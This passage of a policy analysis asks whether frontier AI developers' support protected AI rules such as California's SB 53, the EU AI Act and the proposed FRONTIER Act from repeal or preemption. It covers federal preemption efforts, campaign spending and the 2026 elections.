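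A short incident summary would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, that the definitions were too narrow or that companies did not report incidents. Comparing each developer's framework from before September 2025 with its later versions would tell us more. A company has a reason to make its promises vaguer once breaking them is against the law. If several developers made theirs vaguer, SB 53 would have weakened the voluntary commitments that it turned into legal duties.

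## Has developer support protected AI rules so far?

Since January 2025, opponents of AI rules have tried several times to remove, block or delay them. These attempts are the best direct evidence on the third premise, that developers' support keeps a restriction in force when someone attacks it. Governments made most of the attempts, in several cases with the support of large AI companies.

### Attacks from Washington

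In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every three months, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, as the Republican platform had promised.

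The duty cost developers very little, and none of them campaigned prominently to save it. This is weak evidence of how they would respond to a threat to a profitable rule, because the duty didn't cover smaller competitors and so gave large developers no protection from them. Developers also had no vote to lobby on, since a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. An executive order is therefore a poor basis for a durable rule, whoever supports it.

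The second attack came in May 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a budget bill. Microsoft, Google and Meta reportedly lobbied for the freeze, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

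Anthropic opposed the freeze, but one company's opposition can't explain such a wide margin of defeat, especially when three larger companies supported the freeze. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had written to Congress against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the main sponsor in the Senate, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. The campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), also credited social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals with the defeat. Most of these opponents were defending laws on subjects such as deepfakes and chatbots for children, and California had not yet passed SB 53.

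The opposition was probably weaker than the vote suggests. Once senators could see that the freeze would lose, few wanted to be on record supporting it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. By November Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were trying to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The Commerce Department had to list those laws (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The technology industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion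 Draft* (2026), while Democrats and some of Trump's supporters objected.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court to strike down the state AI laws or Congress to displace them. Neither had done so by the end of November 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that federal law already displaces some state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to displace them.

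The pressure may still have helped to remove one law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, both sued over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled, and that the new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, relies mainly on notices. Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

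In Utah, the White House stopped a bill before it became law. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used the same thresholds as SB 53 and also required safety plans and incident reports. It added a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate. Fiefia now says he withdrew it and will bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

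Neither account mentions a frontier developer that defended the bill. If a company lobbied for it privately, that wasn't enough to save it. The bill did not hurt Fiefia politically. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

### Europe's delay and the order against Anthropic

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, a new law postponed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were also late, so the European Commission had a reason to delay that didn't depend on lobbying. The Next Web reports that only 36 people are responsible for enforcement.

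OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had a reason not to defend duties that fell mainly on other companies, because those companies are mostly their customers rather than their rivals. If a bank has to spend more on paperwork before it can use AI to assess loans, it may buy less AI.

The EU did not postpone its duties for general-purpose models, which most of the large developers had accepted by signing the code of practice. This is only weak evidence that rules with industry support last longer, because the duties had already applied since August 2025, and suspending a duty that companies are already following is harder than postponing one that has not begun.

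The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 restricted a developer far more than any of these laws, but it lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department used export controls (rules on what companies may supply to foreigners) to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less stable than a statute.

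Here the restricted company, Anthropic, opposed the rule. Its competitors had something to gain from the order, since customers who couldn't use Anthropic's models might have turned to theirs. But they also had good reason not to defend it, because the government could have done the same to any of them, as OpenAI was finding out.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most important federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill counts a developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

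| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
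| Very large | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Keep an independent verification organisation to assess continually whether risks are at an acceptable level |

The spending tests resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they invest. A company earning about $17 million a year would reach $50 million in three years, so spending mostly determines which companies count as large. But a laboratory with no sales would stay out of the upper tiers no matter how much it spent. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The bill would therefore give those companies almost no protection from small rivals.

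The bill has much more substance than SB 53. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verification organisations. These organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that SB 53 lacks. However, an optimistic enough estimate of the benefits could justify a lot of risk. The bill (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) also gives the organisations a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the organisation had warned the developer and proposed an adequate remedy.

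If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so developers would gain some protection from improvised orders like the one against Anthropic.

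Ordinary violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million a day. OpenAI's revenue is about $137 million a day at its reported rate, so a $10 million daily penalty would take about 7% of it until the company complied. Wilfully defying an order would also be a crime, which might worry executives more.

Section 9 of the July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the section was aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and enforced their general laws.

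This was narrower than Obernolte and Trahan had first suggested. Their discussion draft in June, the Great American AI Act, would have imposed a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet but would do more harm than good because of its preemption. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

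On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that made Section 9 a minimum standard, so state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosures when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

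Many groups support part of the bill.

| Group | Outside checks on developers | Displacing state law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supports the bill's compulsory audits, but not the bill as a whole | Asked in June for Congress to displace state laws on the same risks |
| Anthropic | Wants outside evaluators, in its own draft bill | Its draft would displace state frontier laws. Amodei now wants mainly a floor |
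| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group | — | Wants one national standard |
| AI safety groups | Support them | Want a narrow clause, a floor or nothing |
| EPIC | — | Wants Congress to match the strongest state protections |

The safety groups' reactions show how much the last column mattered. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing. She had been concerned about the June draft but called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", citing its audits and narrower preemption. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said disclosure and outside audits already had support from both safety advocates and the large developers.

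### Preemption as a bargain

A company can sincerely support a federal law and still end up with fewer restrictions than before. Suppose a federal bill would require audits that cost a developer $5 million a year. The developer also thinks there is a 30% chance that states will require monitoring costing it $100 million a year, which is an expected cost of $30 million a year.

| | Federal audits | Expected cost of state monitoring | Total |
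|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | none | $30 million | $30 million |
| Federal law that displaces the states | $5 million | none | $5 million |
| Federal law that sets a floor | $5 million | $30 million | $35 million |

The developer should campaign for the bill if it displaces state law and against it if it sets a floor, even though both versions require the same audits. In either case, it can truthfully say that it has no objection to audits. If the bill displaces state law, however, the public gives up the chance of monitoring.

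A federal law that blocks state AI rules could be quite durable. If Congress repealed it, states could start regulating again, so developers would have a lasting reason to defend it. They have no such reason to defend a federal floor, which leaves states free to set stricter rules. Self-interest may therefore protect a federal AI law best when the law has removed stricter state ones.

The case for national rules rests on more than companies' wish for lighter ones. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, argues that states can define the same AI product differently or make contradictory demands, and that small businesses find this hardest to manage. CCIA also says that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on CCIA's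 own assumptions.

The bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn was a bargain of this kind. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that it would have displaced much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act while requiring less in return. Evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a licence. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would consider the harm an order would do to the developer and its users but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. States could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the department could not tighten the standards later.

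Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that, under the bill, the government could intervene only over an imminent disaster on the scale SB 53 calls catastrophic. The break-in at Hugging Face was far smaller than that.

Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic's draft bill contradicts that statement only if the bill was weak, although Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls it a contradiction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had criticised the June draft, thought Anthropic's bill was "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it handled companies' security and AI systems that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act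 did.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the company would revise the clause. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a law that didn't limit regulation in some way. thezvi answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic itself had made a condition for overriding the states. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor. If Anthropic writes its next draft that way, it will have given up the part of the deal that would have saved it the most trouble.

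### Campaign spending

Developers and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $25 million, and that the OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife were also large donors. Anthropic significantly backed Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, and announced a $20 million gift to the affiliated Public First Action in February 2026.

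| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker that Stan cites counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats.

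Meta ran its own campaign, mainly at the state level. It set up committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support candidates who favoured the industry. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million.

The largest fight between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so if the aim was to warn other legislators away from AI laws, the message was muddled. The victory also cost Leading the Future a second gift of $25 million, which Brockman cancelled after many OpenAI employees objected.

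Elsewhere, the money had even less effect on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Groups close to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

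Public First is the closest example in AI to Yandle's bootleggers paying for the Baptists' campaign, except that Anthropic funded the group openly. It helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law. Both might well have won anyway in such a good year for Democrats.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and gained six governorships for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

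The two networks can't take much credit for this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both had largely stopped supporting candidates in the general election. Data centres also worry people for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models, such as electricity bills, so a vote against a data centre isn't necessarily a vote for SB 53.

The new Democratic majority still can't pass a strong AI law by itself. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Londono (2026) warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take every Democrat plus eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans.

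But the same obstacles protect the state laws. Anyone who wants Congress to displace SB 53 now has to get the bill through two chambers with Democratic majorities. A federal deadlock leaves the state laws in force, whether or not OpenAI or Anthropic supports them. Lau and colleagues also expect states to move faster than Congress.

### Who protected the rules

| Attack | Who defended the rule | Result | Did developers' support matter? |
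|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 reporting duty | Nobody with much influence over Trump | Duty ended | No sign of it |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws | Governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and Anthropic | Freeze removed | Probably a little |
| December 2025 order | States and civil liberties groups | State laws mostly remain, but Colorado replaced its AI Act | No sign of it, and xAI joined the attack |
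| White House letter on Utah's HB 286 | The bill's sponsor | Bill died | No sign of it |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Mainly civil society groups | Duties postponed | No, companies asked for the delay |
| Export control on Anthropic's models | The administration, briefly | Lifted within weeks | No, the developer opposed it |

The freeze is the only attack in the table that failed outright, and it had the broadest opposition. Its failure is better evidence of the influence of voters, governors and child-safety groups than of companies' influence.

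The exceptions in preemption proposals also suggest that developer support gives laws little protection. The White House's March 2026 framework, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would all have let states keep protecting children. But the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have displaced SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the laws with the most support from frontier developers. The companies can reply that similar federal duties would have replaced these laws. Even so, parents' groups got an exemption for the laws they cared about, while developers did not seek one for the laws they had supported.

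The timing of the floor also suggests that voters may have influenced it. They voted on 3 November, Trahan changed her bill on the 19th, and Amodei published his support for a floor on the 30th. Safety groups had been demanding the change since June. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of the industry's spending. Public anger could explain both why developers became friendlier to regulation in 2026 and why politicians protected it. If so, the developers' support would be a result of the rules' popularity rather than the reason the rules survived.

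Governors have been less dependable in protecting AI rules. Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. But Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, Kathy Hochul of New York weakened the RAISE Act, and Jared Polis of Colorado signed a bill that removed much of his state's AI law.

Developers may still have had effects that these cases would miss. OpenAI's acceptance of SB 53 makes it harder for opponents to call the law unworkable, and might discourage some attacks before they are made. If this effect were strong, though, the White House might have been less confident about calling Utah's similar bill unfixable.

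### Laws too young to judge

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, less than a year ago. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Their survival so far is very weak evidence that they will last. A law with a 20% chance of repeal each year has an 80% chance of surviving its first year, and a law with a 2% chance of repeal has a 98% chance, so one year of survival does little to distinguish them. Ten years would distinguish them much better, because the chances of survival would be about 11% and 82%. Even then, a law could still be repealed, since Congress ended the airlines' federal protection after forty years.

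These laws have also hardly faced an attack that would test the developers' support. The Senate rejected the ten-year freeze before SB 53 existed, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would replace SB 53 with similar duties. The ban that Trump and Scalise wanted in the defence bill came closer to such a test. Common Dreams quotes Public Citizen's warning that it would remove state protections without creating any federal ones. But Congress left the ban out before SB 53 had taken effect. A better test would be a bill that had a real chance of passing and would abolish the state laws without replacing them. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to decide whether to use money and political favours to keep rules that they could easily follow voluntarily.
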